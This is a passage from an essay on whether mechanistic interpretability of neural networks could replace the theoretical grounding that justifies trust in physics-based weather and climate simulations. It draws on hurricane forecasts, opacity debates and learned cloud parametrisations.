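# Mechanistic interpretability as a substitute for theoretical grounding of learned models

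## Simulations, learned models and the problem of opacity

Scientists use computer models to study things too large for a laboratory, such as the atmosphere or a galaxy. In the older kind of model, a simulation, scientists write down equations based on theory and a computer works through them. A neural network is a program with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights, which an automatic procedure tunes until the outputs match recorded data. Nobody writes down the method the finished network uses to turn inputs into outputs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover that method by examining and altering the network's internal parts. If they succeed, scientists might be able to trust a network for reasons similar to those that theory gives for trusting a simulation.

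Weather forecasters already use both kinds of model side by side. On 25 October 2025, Tropical Storm Melissa was barely moving south-east of Jamaica, and the models' forecasts of its path differed. The Global Forecast System (GFS), the main American weather model, solves equations for the motion of air. Its forecasts had been farther east than the others since the storm formed, and they showed a turn out to sea that never happened. Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out, but for very different reasons* (2025) put their average error five days ahead at about 500 miles, based on preliminary figures. Google DeepMind's model, a neural network trained on past weather, produced forecasts at the southern and western edge of the range, with Melissa drifting west. Melissa went west, then turned north and struck south-western Jamaica on 28 October as a Category 5 hurricane,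 the highest category. Reinhart, in *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*, ranked DeepMind's model first for the storm's track, well ahead of every other individual model.

On the 25th, someone defending the GFS forecast could point to the model's theoretical grounding, meaning that its structure derives from theory supported by evidence from outside the model. Physicists had tested the laws of fluids and heat long before anyone programmed a computer with them. Someone defending the network's forecast could point to its record. The forecaster on duty used this reasoning in the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 17* (2025), which gave weight to the AI models because they had been the best guides to storm tracks so far that season, and discounted the GFS. Philosophers called computational reliabilists would consider a good enough record sufficient reason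 to believe a model's forecasts. Many meteorologists seem less sure. In October 2026 DeepMind's model again did better, placing the landfall of Hurricane Isaias in the Florida Panhandle while conventional models first pointed towards Louisiana. The hurricane researcher Brian McNoldy told KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) that the success left him a little uncomfortable: "we like to know why you're getting the right answer".

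Melissa does not show that machine learning has defeated physics. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs one model of each kind, and Magnusson and Prates, in *Hurricane Melissa*, found that both turned the storm north too early. Some runs of the physics-based model caught the storm's rapid strengthening, but the learned model missed it entirely. Over the whole 2025 Atlantic season, Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, found DeepMind's model slightly better than the official track forecasts up to three days ahead. At four and five days, the European physics-based model came close to DeepMind's, while the GFS was among the worst. The GFS and the European model rest on the same physics, so theoretical grounding does not guarantee a good forecast. It is supposed to contribute to warrant, meaning whatever makes it reasonable to believe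 a model's output, and a reasonable belief can turn out false.

### From theory to forecast, and from data to forecast

A simulation starts from theory. The modeller picks out the equations that matter for the target system, which is the part of the world under study, here the atmosphere. These equations describe quantities that vary smoothly in space and time, and usually nobody can solve them with pen and paper. So the modeller divides space into cells and time into steps, and replaces each equation with a rule for updating every cell. This is discretisation. In the simplest case a wind of speed u carries warmer or cooler air along a line, and theory gives

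∂T/∂t = −u · ∂T/∂x

which means that the temperature T at a point changes at a rate set by the wind speed and by how steeply temperature varies along the line. One common discrete version is

T_new(i) = T(i) − (u·Δt/Δx) · (T(i) − T(i−1))

where T(i) is the temperature in cell i, cell i−1 is its neighbour upwind, Δx is the width of a cell and Δt the length of a step. With a wind of 10 metres per second, cells 10 kilometres wide and steps of 100 seconds, the factor in the first bracket is 0.1. A cell at 20 degrees with an 18-degree cell upwind of it therefore cools to 19.8 degrees in one step. Programmers turn rules like this into code, and a computer runs the code from an estimate of today's weather, step after step, until it reaches the day of the forecast.

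Each stage adds something that is not in the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) explains that the machine only approximates the solution to the original equations. Changing the programming language or compiler can change the result. Some processes, such as cloud formation, are also too small or too complex for the cells to represent, so the modeller inserts a parametrisation, a simplified formula whose constants may have little basis in theory. The philosopher Eric Winsberg's account of simulation centres on such choices.

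A learned model starts from an architecture: engineers decide how many simple units the network will have, in what layers, and which units connect to which. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds them up and passes the sum through a fixed function. Next come the data. For weather these can be pairs of records, the state of the atmosphere at one moment and its state some hours later. The engineers then choose a loss, a formula that scores how far the network's outputs fall from the recorded answers, such as the average squared difference. The weights begin as random numbers, and the training procedure adjusts each of them over and over by the rule

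w_new = w − η · ∂L/∂w

where L is the loss and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Every weight moves a little in whichever direction lowers the loss. When the loss stops improving, the engineers freeze the weights, and the fitted network is the model.

Dan Brown of the National Hurricane Center said in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that physics-based models provided the baseline on which engineers trained the AI models. In a network trained this way, theory shapes only the training examples. Training adjusts the weights to match the records closely, however the network achieves the match, so a set of weights that violated the conservation of energy would still score well if its errors on the training data were small.

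There are therefore two algorithms. Engineers write the training algorithm and understand it thoroughly. Training produces the second algorithm, which the fitted network carries out when it makes a forecast. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, separates the two because computer scientists ask for transparency about both, and someone can know how training works without knowing what algorithm it produced.

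### Opaque with every step in view

Most later work on this problem begins from definitions that the philosopher Paul Humphreys gave in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if and only if X does not know, at t, all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process. It is essentially epistemically opaque to X if and only if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all of them. Further study might therefore remove the weaker kind of opacity, but it cannot remove essential opacity.

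Humphreys was writing about simulations, which can be opaque even though a programmer has written down every step, because they involve too many calculations for a person to check. The same is true of a network, even though its architecture and weights fix every multiplication it performs. A person who checked one multiplication per second without sleep would need about 32 years for a billion of them, and a single modern forecast of either kind takes far more than that. A model can therefore be opaque without being secret. In August 2026, Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) announced that the company was open-sourcing its cyclone model. Humphreys put some of the blame on the speed of computers. Creel rightly replies that speed is irrelevant, because one can always go through a stored record of the computation afterwards, though doing so would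 take longer than a human life. By Humphreys's definitions, then, both the GFS and DeepMind's network are opaque, and essentially so if the individual calculations count as relevant elements.

In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) objects that Humphreys never specifies what an epistemically relevant element is, and that either way of specifying it causes problems. If the elements are large, such as the calculation of the whole atmosphere's state at one moment, there are few enough for a scientist to inspect their results, so the simulation is not opaque. If they are single additions, nobody could know them all, but it is hard to see why anyone should have to, any more than an astronomer has to know every component of a telescope. Beisbart proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and to understand why its outcomes arise.

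This seems the better definition for comparing the two kinds of model, because it allows degrees and because someone can follow the steps of a computation without understanding its outcome. Humphreys borrows an example from the physicist Steven Weinberg, in which a computer tracks every molecule in a glass of water and prints the results on tape. Its owner could search the tape for a long time without recognising turbulence or temperature in it. A basis in theory does not always prevent opacity. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) argues that simulations of the hot plasma around Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, are opaque because modellers do not fully understand what makes them succeed or fail, even though their equations come from general relativity and the physics of magnetised fluids.

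### Three levels of transparency

If both kinds of model are opaque, McNoldy's unease about only one of them needs an explanation. Creel's analysis provides one by dividing transparency into three forms. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and input data. Creel argues that a system can have any one of these without the others.

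The developers of a simulation mostly know its algorithm, since they chose the equations and the rules for approximating them. Their knowledge is incomplete because of kludges, local repairs that keep the program working but have no theoretical motive. Climate modellers join separate models of air, ocean, ice and vegetation, and as repairs accumulate where the models meet, the algorithm that the program follows may drift away from the one in the documentation. At the level of code, the problem is size. Creel describes how scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, calculated the same function with two standard software packages and discovered coding errors that cosmologists using the packages had not known about. Melissa is an example at the level of the run. According to Magnusson and Prates, even after aircraft had measured the storm thoroughly, the starting state that the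 European Centre fed to its forecasts had the storm's intensity wrong by about 60 hectopascals of pressure. Meteorologists could locate that error in the inputs and ask whether the storm was too small for the method that turns observations into a starting state.

A network is almost the opposite case. Its code is short, and anyone with the weights can easily trace how each unit responds to a given input, all the way to the output, which gives a thin kind of structural transparency. But the units are so small, simple and numerous that a complete map of them explains very little, and the algorithm they jointly carry out remains unknown. A network's runs are as easy to log as any other program's, though for a learned model one would also want to know about the training run. Creel's example is the software that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. If police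 arrest one group more readily than another for the same conduct, scores built on arrest records will reflect the difference, and no one could detect this by reading the code.

Simulations and learned models differ mainly at the level of the algorithm. People who write a simulation start with an algorithm and write code to carry it out, whereas engineers who train a network have the code but don't know the algorithm. Because the levels are independent, no amount of tracing will automatically reveal the algorithm, so someone has to look for it.

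### Looking for the algorithm

That search is called mechanistic interpretability. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an attempt to explain a network as a biologist explains a cell, by identifying parts and showing how their organised interactions produce the behaviour. Such an explanation can be tested by changing the parts it identifies, which should change the behaviour if they are the right ones.

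Most researchers assume that the important parts are features, which are patterns or directions in the network's activations (the numbers its units put out) that stand for some property of the input. A weather network, for example, might have a feature that rises and falls with wind shear. Early work on image networks looked for features in single units, but units often respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers now think that networks store more features than they have units by spreading each feature across many units in overlapping directions, which is called superposition. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out a recognisable step, such as combining a shear feature with a sea-temperature feature to estimate whether a storm will strengthen. Describing the circuits and their connections would amount to describing the algorithm.

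Probing is the simplest way to look for a feature. The researcher records a network's activations on many inputs and fits a small separate model, often a linear one, to predict some property of the inputs from those activations. If the small model predicts well, the information is present at that place in the network, though the network may not use it.

Ablation tests whether a network uses a particular component. The researcher sets the component's activations to zero, or to their average, and runs the network again. A worse output shows that the component mattered for that task on those inputs, but not what it was doing. An unchanged output does not show that the network normally ignores the component, since other components may compensate for its loss.

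Activation patching is a more specific method. The researcher runs the network on two inputs that differ in one respect, such as the same storm over warm water and over cool water, then copies the activations at one location in the network from the first run into the second. If the output shifts towards that of the first run, that location carries information that causes the outputs to differ. Researchers usually support claims about a circuit by repeating this across the network to trace a route from input to output.

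A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo superposition by rewriting the first network's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. They then examine which inputs activate each feature and name it if they can. This gives them a list of candidate features that nobody had to guess in advance, but the list depends on the settings they choose. Some settings divide one feature into several narrower ones (feature splitting), and researchers have no principled way to choose between the resulting lists. Williams and colleagues doubt that a uniquely correct list exists, and suggest judging each by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand.

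All of this differs from methods that relate inputs to outputs without examining how the model works inside. The best known is LIME, which Creel discusses at length. It queries a model with many variations on a single input and fits a simple linear formula to the outputs, so that a doctor can see which symptoms weighed most in a diagnosis. That may be useful, but two networks that gave the same outputs would get the same formula even if they worked in entirely different ways. Accuracy statistics, including those that favour DeepMind's model, have the same limit. For example, one program might add whole numbers by carrying digits from column to column, while another looks up the answer in a table of all pairs of numbers below 100. No test of outputs on numbers below 100 could distinguish the two programs, but inspecting their algorithms would, and would also show that the lookup table fails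 on 100 plus 3.

Williams and colleagues warn against making too much of this contrast. Ablation and patching also measure changes in behaviour, and a well-designed study of a network's mistakes can rule out some algorithms before anyone examines its internals. Mechanistic work is distinctive because it makes claims about how the network arrives at its outputs.

For a learned weather model, such a claim would fill the gap at the level of the algorithm. It would not make the algorithm a good account of the atmosphere, which complicates the comparison with a simulation, whose equations had support from outside evidence before anyone turned them into code. If researchers worked out the algorithm that a learned model computes, could that knowledge warrant the model's outputs about a target system, as theoretical grounding does for a simulation? How much of the network would they have to understand?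 Would understanding only part of it remove opacity, or move it somewhere else?

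## What established theory contributes to trust in a simulation

Weather forecasters can go by a model's record because they find out within days whether it was right about a storm. Climate scientists have no such record for the end of this century, so they depend much more on theoretical grounding. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, said in 2001 that models could simulate climate change reliably only if they adequately represented the processes behind it, according to the philosopher Kawamleh (2021), in *Can Machines Learn How Clouds Work?*

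Climate scientists also check whether a model fits past observations and whether other models agree with it. The usual reasoning, which *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence* (O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues, 2025) quotes from Baumberger, Knutti and Hirsch Hadorn, is that if several models fit the data and agree on a result, they have probably captured the processes that produce it. But modellers may have adjusted all the models to the same data, and the models may share mistakes. Baumberger and colleagues therefore count support from background knowledge as a further reason for confidence. Physical laws are the best-tested part of that knowledge, and they can help in at least four ways.

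### Four jobs that theory does

One contribution of established theory is evidence gathered outside the simulation. If physicists have tested a law in many other settings, their evidence supports a simulation built on it before the simulation has produced any output. For example, physicists can measure in a laboratory how strongly water vapour absorbs and emits heat radiation. O'Loughlin and colleagues describe how Collins and colleagues used updated information of this kind in 2002 to rewrite the radiation formulas in the Community Atmosphere Model, an American climate model, instead of simply adjusting them until the climate came out right. The new formulas substantially improved the model's simulated climate.

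Outside evidence can also count against a model. A common assumption in climate models was that storm clouds grow only where the air is unstable, meaning that a rising parcel of moist air would keep rising. Kawamleh recounts that in 1979 Thompson and colleagues found, from observations over the eastern Atlantic, that there was more storm activity where the air was less unstable. The finding reduced confidence in every model containing the assumption, however well it fitted the climate record.

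Theory also gives a reason to expect success under extrapolation, that is, in conditions unlike those in which anyone has tested the model. Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *No Epoch Like the Present*, built a small physical model of the sunlight and heat radiation reaching the ground. For the heat it uses the Stefan–Boltzmann law,

F = ε · σ · T⁴

where F is the energy radiated per square metre each second, T is the temperature in kelvin, σ is a constant of nature and ε, the emissivity, is a number between 0 and 1 for how well the material radiates. A perfect radiator (ε = 1) gives off about 390 watts per square metre at 288 K and about 412 at 292 K. The fourth power comes from thermodynamics and holds for furnaces and stars, so a few degrees of warming are no reason to doubt it. The emissivity of air is less secure, because it depends on humidity and cloud, and the researchers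 had to estimate that dependence from data. The whole model had only 38 adjustable numbers. The researchers fitted it to the months of June to August and tested it on the other seasons, where its accuracy held up better than that of any neural network they tried. It was also the least accurate of all the models in the season they had fitted it to.

A third benefit is knowing in advance where a model should fail. The rule for moving warm and cool air along a line, from the previous section, can serve as an example. Writing c for u·Δt/Δx and rearranging gives

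T_new(i) = (1 − c) · T(i) + c · T(i−1)

As long as c, the number of cell widths the wind crosses in one time step, is between 0 and 1, the new temperature is a weighted average of two old ones and lies between them. If c is 1.5, a cell at 20 degrees with an 18-degree cell upwind of it drops to 17 degrees, colder than either, and errors like this grow with every step. A programmer can therefore work out, without running the program, that with a wind of 10 metres per second and cells 10 kilometres wide, it will go wrong if the time step is longer than 1,000 seconds. Climate modellers likewise know to doubt their simulated clouds before their winds, because the cells of a climate model are around 50 to 100 kilometres wide and a cloud may measure a few hundred metres, as Rasp, Pritchard and Gentine (2018) point out in *Deep learning to represent sub-grid processes in climate models*.

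Finally, modellers can often trace an error to a particular step. In 2021 Zhu and colleagues simulated the coldest part of the last ice age with CESM2, a new version of a leading American climate model. The simulation became unstable, which had not happened with the previous version. When modellers put back the old formulas for cloud droplets and ice crystals, the instability disappeared, and they found that someone had specified the concentrations of these particles wrongly. O'Loughlin and colleagues note that the standard comparison runs had not revealed the fault. So a model well grounded in theory failed at extrapolation, but its builders could find out why and repair it.

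The philosophers Lenhard and Winsberg argue that a climate model's behaviour results from its modules interacting while it runs, which can make it impossible to trace an error to a single module. O'Loughlin and colleagues accept this and conclude that modellers understand their models to varying degrees. Some errors are easier to trace. In 1995, atmospheric models implied that the southern oceans carried heat north, towards the equator, when it should flow towards the pole. Gleckler and colleagues suspected that the error came from the models' clouds. They replaced the models' figures for the effect of clouds on radiation with observed ones and recalculated, and the calculated heat flow was then towards the pole.

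A substitute for theoretical grounding would have to do all four of these jobs, except any that scientists can show they don't need.

### How much of a simulation theory covers

Established theory justifies only part of a simulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Winsberg describes inferences from simulations as downward, motley and autonomous. They are downward because modellers usually begin with an accepted theory, which provides much of the justification for their conclusions about the target system. They are motley because the results also depend on parametrisations, numerical methods, coding tricks, deliberate fictions, hardware and a great deal of calibration. They are autonomous because scientists tend to use simulations where data are sparse, so comparison with observations alone cannot justify the results.

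Frigg and Reiss replied that none of this is new, since models worked out with pencil and paper have the same features. Winsberg answered that the combination is new. Novelty hardly matters for trust, because either way there are too few observations to check the whole result, and too much of the program lies outside the theory for the theory to justify it. More important here is the philosopher Wendy Parker's objection that the account fits physics and neighbouring fields, where there are theories to start from, but fits the social sciences much less well. She adds that a precise forecast needs stricter justification than a claim about how systems of some kind generally behave.

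Parametrisations are the most familiar part of a simulation that theory only partly covers. Kawamleh explains that neither basic physics nor observation fixes the values of many of their constants, so modellers tune them until the output matches past data. That match is then weaker evidence for the model, because a tuned model would match the past whether or not it represented the processes properly. Theory supports at most the form of the formula, so it gives no independent support for the tuned constants and does not justify extrapolating with them.

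Incomplete theory can still be useful, as it was in research on clouds and warming. In 2001 the IPCC could not say whether changes in clouds would amplify warming or dampen it. In its most recent full assessment, it has high confidence that they will amplify it. O'Loughlin and colleagues give part of the credit to better formulas for the low, flat clouds that cover much of the ocean. Grenier and Bretherton had added the cooling of cloud tops as they radiate heat, which drives these clouds, and had improved the calculation where temperature and humidity change sharply above them. The new formulas still needed tuning, but the modellers knew from physics what the old ones had left out.

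### False assumptions that work

Theory's contribution is harder to see when modellers put in something they know to be false. The standard example is artificial viscosity. A shock wave, such as the front of an explosion, is a jump in pressure and density far thinner than any cell in the simulation, and the discretised equations produce false ripples around it. Modellers remove the ripples by treating the fluid as much more viscous than it is, which spreads the shock over several cells. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports Winsberg's view that the added viscosity is a fiction within a nonfictional model, because the modellers want the simulation as a whole to represent the fluid accurately.

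If a false assumption improves the results, the truth of the theory cannot fully explain why simulations work. But theory gives modellers a reason to believe that this false assumption is harmless. Conservation of mass, momentum and energy determines how much the pressure and density change across a shock, whatever the viscosity. The false viscosity changes the thickness of the shock, so a modeller who knows the theory will trust the simulated pressure and ignore the simulated thickness.

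The Arakawa operator is a more difficult case. In the 1950s the first simulation of the general circulation of the atmosphere broke down after some weeks of simulated time because small discretisation errors compounded. Akio Arakawa fixed this in the 1960s with a discrete version of the equations that kept constant both the flow's total kinetic energy and a measure of how much it swirls. Two-dimensional flow without friction conserves both, but real air constantly loses kinetic energy to friction. Arakawa's method therefore has a basis in established theory, but its main attraction was that it stopped the simulation from breaking down.

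Engineers often divide the checking of a simulation into verification, which is checking that the computer has solved the equations correctly, and validation, which is checking that they were the right equations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Winsberg uses cases like Arakawa's to argue against a clean division. If modellers choose equations partly because they cancel out discretisation errors, nobody can check the equations and the solution separately. The modellers have adjusted the two together by trial and error, and much of their confidence comes from seeing that the combination works. For that part of a simulation, its defenders rely on its track record, as the defenders of a neural network do.

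Some simulations have no governing theory. In 1971 Thomas Schelling placed squares of two colours on a chessboard and gave each a preference for neighbours of its own colour. Even a mild preference produced a fully segregated board after enough rounds. Economists and epidemiologists now use many of these agent-based simulations, in which each individual follows local rules and no overall equation applies. Generating something that looks like a phenomenon is weak evidence that a simulation accounts for it, because many different rules could produce a segregated board. Some users nevertheless treat the resemblance as enough. Schelling's rule is not based on physics, so it has little outside support and gives no reason to expect that it would hold in another city.

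One of the four benefits, the ability to trace errors, is available without established theory. Schelling's rules came from no such theory, but he had written them and knew what each was for. If his board had behaved oddly, he could have changed one rule and run it again to find out whether that rule was responsible. Tracing errors thus seems to depend on knowing the algorithm, whereas outside support and extrapolation depend on evidence that the algorithm suits the target system.

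### Whether warrant passes from theory to simulation

Philosophers disagree about whether anyone is entitled to believe a simulation's output solely because programmers built it with reasonable care from a well-supported theory.

Those who think established theory contributes to trust in a simulation draw on Tyler Burge, who argued that people may rely on their senses, and on what others tell them, without first collecting evidence that these sources are reliable. This entitlement, as Burge called it, holds only other things being equal, but most of what anyone knows depends on it. He extended the idea to mathematical proofs that use a computer. In 2014 Barberousse and Vorms extended it to simulations, arguing that the output gets its warrant from the experts who built the program, the methods they used and the underlying mathematics. Beisbart argued in 2017 that people may treat simulations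 as they treat testimony. According to Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, his condition is that someone may believe the result if they are justified in believing that the program works as intended.

Symons and Alvarado replied in 2019 that Burge's argument covers only what he called transparent conveyors. A computer that checks a proof is one if the reasons for believing its answer are of the same kind as the reasons for believing ordinary mathematics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they argue that simulations are different because calibration and approximation raise questions that only empirical evidence can settle. They also deny that one may assume that a simulation works, since large simulations are often new, or combine parts that no one has combined before, and their reliability is therefore in doubt. Similarly, the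 soundness of arithmetic is not enough reason to trust a person's sums; the person must also have shown that they can add.

Alvarado (2020), in *Computer Simulations as Scientific Instruments*, contrasts the trust scientists need in simulations with a driver's trust at a green light. The driver may assume that cars on the other road will stop, without knowing anything about their drivers, unless one of the cars is swerving. Alvarado argues that scientists have never accepted telescopes or other instruments so easily, and that simulations are instruments. Without a higher standard, he thinks, scientists would have no better reason to trust simulations than worshippers have to trust an oracle.

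The entitlement holds only when other things are equal, so a defender could say that known bugs or doubtful parametrisations cancel it. But motley simulations nearly always have such problems, so the entitlement would rarely apply to the simulations that people argue about. Symons and Alvarado seem to be right on this point. Theory may still contribute to trust. In a passage that Buijsman and Durán quote, Symons and Alvarado themselves want trust to rest on "empirical evidence, good engineering practice, and established theoretical principles", though they deny that the warrant passes automatically. Buijsman and Durán fairly complain that this leaves it unclear what such grounding involves.

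Modellers extend the justification for a theory to a program one step at a time. To verify a solution, they run the program on finer and finer grids and check whether its output converges and how fast. For the rule about warm and cool air, mathematicians have proved that halving both the cell width and the time step should roughly halve the error once the grid is fine enough. If a programmer halves both and the error barely falls, the code probably contains a mistake. If the error falls as expected, the programmer has evidence that the program does what the theory requires, so whatever supports the theory also supports the program.

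This only works where there is an equation for the program to approximate. A tuned formula for clouds does not approximate an exact equation that a finer grid would reveal, so modellers have to justify it with observations or more detailed simulations. The two answers in the dispute can therefore each hold for different parts of a simulation. Theory supports the parts that modellers can check against it, and they have to justify the rest separately. Computational reliabilists would base trust in the whole simulation on a good track record and other external signs of reliability.

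### Learned clouds in a warmer climate

Climate modellers have started replacing the weakest part of their simulations, the tuned formulas for clouds, with neural networks. Yuval, one of the researchers doing this, told Communications of the ACM that learning from detailed data gives them "a data-driven approach instead of a simplified theory" and should be much more accurate. The rest of the simulation is unchanged, so these hybrids are a good way to see what happens when one component lacks theoretical grounding.

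Kawamleh argues that they become less reliable, and her main evidence is the experiment by Rasp and colleagues, who began with a climate model of a planet covered entirely by ocean, without seasons. Each of the model's large cells contained a small simulation with columns 4 kilometres wide, fine enough to form storm clouds directly but very slow. The researchers trained a network with roughly half a million weights on one year of the model's output, about 140 million examples, to imitate the small simulations and the radiation calculation. The network received 94 numbers describing a column of air, such as its temperature and humidity at 30 heights, and returned 65 numbers, including how much the air at each height would warm and moisten and how much rain would fall. They then put the network into the climate model and ran the model for five years.

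The network did very well in the climate it had learned from. It reproduced the average climate and the heaviest rain, and ran about 20 times faster than the calculations it replaced. A conventional tuned parametrisation produced two tropical rain belts where there should have been one. The network also approximately conserved energy without being required to.

Rasp and colleagues next changed the sea temperature. When they warmed one side of the tropics by up to 3 K and cooled the other, the network still gave a similar pattern of heating, and average temperatures in the lower atmosphere stayed within 1 K of the original model's. When they warmed the sea everywhere by 4 K, the rain belt faded and unrealistic patterns appeared. A second network, trained only on the warmer world, failed near the poles of the cooler one, where temperatures were lower than any in its training data.

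The 3 K and 4 K results came from different tests, one of a new pattern and the other of a warmer planet. Kawamleh presents them as points on one scale, as if the network had coped with a certain amount of warming and failed just beyond it. Her conclusion that the network did not generalise to the warmer planet still stands. She attributes the failure to the network's not representing any physical process, whereas a conventional parametrisation represents convection (the rising of warm air and sinking of cold) at least indirectly. Modellers can test a representation against outside evidence, as Thompson and colleagues did, and improve it. For a network they can only measure how well its output fits data, and here the data came from a simulation that modellers had already tuned, so a good fit might come from tuning and training alone. She concludes that process representation adds "significant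 and irreducible value" to a model's predictions.

One result in the same experiment doesn't fit this explanation. Rasp and colleagues trained another network on half a year of data from the original climate and half a year from the one 4 K warmer. It performed well in both, and also at the temperatures in between, which were not in its training data. Kawamleh does not discuss this result. The network had no more physics written into it than the one that failed, so lack of physics cannot by itself explain the failure. A simpler explanation is that networks do badly outside the range of their training data. Buijsman and Durán agree with Kawamleh, but one of their own examples also suggests this simpler explanation. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's network for predicting the shapes of proteins, succeeds largely because its training data contain nearly every basic shape that a protein can take.

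Kawamleh could answer that the data for the warmer world depended on theory. Nobody has observations of a planet 4 K warmer, so Rasp and colleagues got their data from the detailed simulation, whose equations they trusted to hold there. The extrapolation therefore relied on theory, and the network only had to interpolate. This is a good answer, but it supports a different conclusion, that the process needs theoretical grounding somewhere. It leaves open whether the component that makes the prediction needs it.

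The rest of her evidence is weaker than it appears. She lists four studies in which learned models failed to generalise, but one, by O'Gorman and Dwyer, used random forests, which combine many decision trees. Another, by Scher and Messori, trained networks on the Lorenz systems, small sets of equations far simpler than a climate model. She also infers what the network had learned from its lack of written equations and its failure in the warmer world. Neither she nor Rasp and colleagues examined its internal parts. A network might have learned a real physical relation that was accurate only over the range it had seen, and a researcher could not distinguish that from memorising by looking only at its outputs.

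Other experiments support her worry about warmer climates and clarify how to address it. O'Loughlin and colleagues describe a comparison by Beucler and colleagues of three networks trained on the same kind of ocean planet. One was unconstrained, one had a penalty in its loss for breaking conservation laws, and one had extra layers that made breaking them impossible. The unconstrained network was the most accurate in the climate it had trained on, but both of the others were more accurate in a climate 4 K warmer. There, its violations of the laws rose from about 460 to about 300,000 on the researchers' measure, while those of the network with the extra layers stayed at practically zero.

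The broadest test so far is the one by Stanley-Clamp and colleagues. They trained 336 models, including leading designs from a public competition, on one season in one region and tested them on the other seasons there. Summer might simply be harder to predict than winter, so they used a relative error,

relative error = (error on summer after training on winter) / (error on summer after training on summer)

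and did the same for every other pair of seasons. A value of 1 means that changing season cost nothing. Across regions and designs, the relative error tended to rise as the two seasons' conditions grew further apart, although for some outputs it stayed level or even fell below 1. The authors also note that most earlier studies testing learned climate models in other climates found some loss of accuracy, among them the studies of ACE2, which learns the whole atmosphere, and NeuralGCM, which joins learned components to a conventional solver for the equations of motion.

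Seasons are only a stand-in for climate change. To justify using them, the researchers trained up to 200 small networks to predict monthly rainfall. In three of four regions, the networks that performed better when the season changed also performed better when trained on 1979–1988 and tested on 2019–2025. However, the world warmed by much less than 4 K between those periods.

They then tried to find which part of the physics made the physical model, with its 38 adjustable numbers, so robust. They kept its division of the problem into clear and cloudy skies, and its choice of which variables matter in each, but replaced the equations with a separately trained network for each part. The result lost less accuracy between seasons than the ordinary networks, and was much more accurate than the physical model in the season used for training. So at least some of theory's benefit for extrapolation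 comes from dividing a problem in the right places, which a model can do without the equations. The researchers took these divisions from existing physics. They suggest that a network might be able to find such divisions in data, but have not yet shown this.

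## The argument that reverse-engineering could do the same job

If researchers recovered a network's algorithm, they could explain what its steps compute, as the authors of a simulation usually can, and scientists could then ask whether those computations suit the target system. This suggests an argument for using reverse-engineering in place of theoretical grounding:

1. Established theory warrants trust in a simulation by telling scientists what each step computes and why it suits the target system.
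2. A trained network also computes a definite algorithm, and people are able to understand it.
3. Researchers can find out what that algorithm is.
4. Scientists can judge the algorithm against what they know about the target system.
5. Therefore, recovering a network's algorithm can warrant trust in its outputs, as theory does for a simulation.

Anyone who applies this argument to a real network has to defend two separate claims. The recovery claim is that the network computes the algorithm that researchers attribute to it. The target claim is that this algorithm suits the target system under the conditions of use. Suppose researchers report that a weather network predicts how fast a storm will strengthen by combining sea temperature with wind shear. They could be wrong about the network, which might instead rely on the time of year. Even if they are right, its forecasts could still fail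 because storms respond differently in warmer oceans.

The philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, come close to this argument when they suggest that scientists may be able to rebuild an opaque network as a transparent model after working out its structure. The conclusion is only that recovery can warrant trust. Scientists who examine a recovered algorithm may find it unsuitable, and that finding would be a defeater, which removes or weakens a reason for trusting a result. The first premise also needs qualifying, since theory covers only part of most simulations. The other premises are more contentious.

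### Whether there is an algorithm to understand

A list of a network's billion multiplications is in one sense a definite algorithm, but it would not help anyone judge a forecast. The second premise requires a much shorter description that is still true of the network.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that such descriptions exist. Their Explanatory View Hypothesis is that networks contain implicit explanations of their own behaviour, which researchers can extract and understand. Their argument is based on compression. A record of a swinging pendulum's positions could fill many pages, but one equation and the starting conditions are enough to reproduce it. Data about the natural world contain many regularities like this, and a network that does well on unseen cases must have learned some of them, at least approximately.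 They call the ideal description of a network's computations its ur-explanation.

If there is an ur-explanation, researchers can be right or wrong about it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation explanatorily faithful over a range of inputs D to the extent that

s_i ≈ x_i at every layer i, for inputs from D

where s_i stands for the intermediate values that the explanation predicts at layer i, and x_i for the network's actual activations there. This is stricter than behavioural faithfulness, which requires only the same final outputs. For example, the digit-carrying and table-lookup programs described earlier are behaviourally faithful to each other on numbers below 100, but their intermediate values are different.

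The range D matters for extrapolation. An explanation could match a network's activations throughout today's climate but not in a warmer one, for example because high temperatures activate units that were idle before. Scientists who want to use the network in the warmer climate need evidence that it still computes the same algorithm.

The compression argument also proves less than the second premise requires. It shows that a network that generalises contains some structure, but people might be unable to understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that some networks have memorised answers or rely on collections of faulty rules of thumb. For the others they propose a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form states that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence that contains explanatory knowledge and belongs to a suitable complexity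 class. Its weak form states that people can understand most of it.

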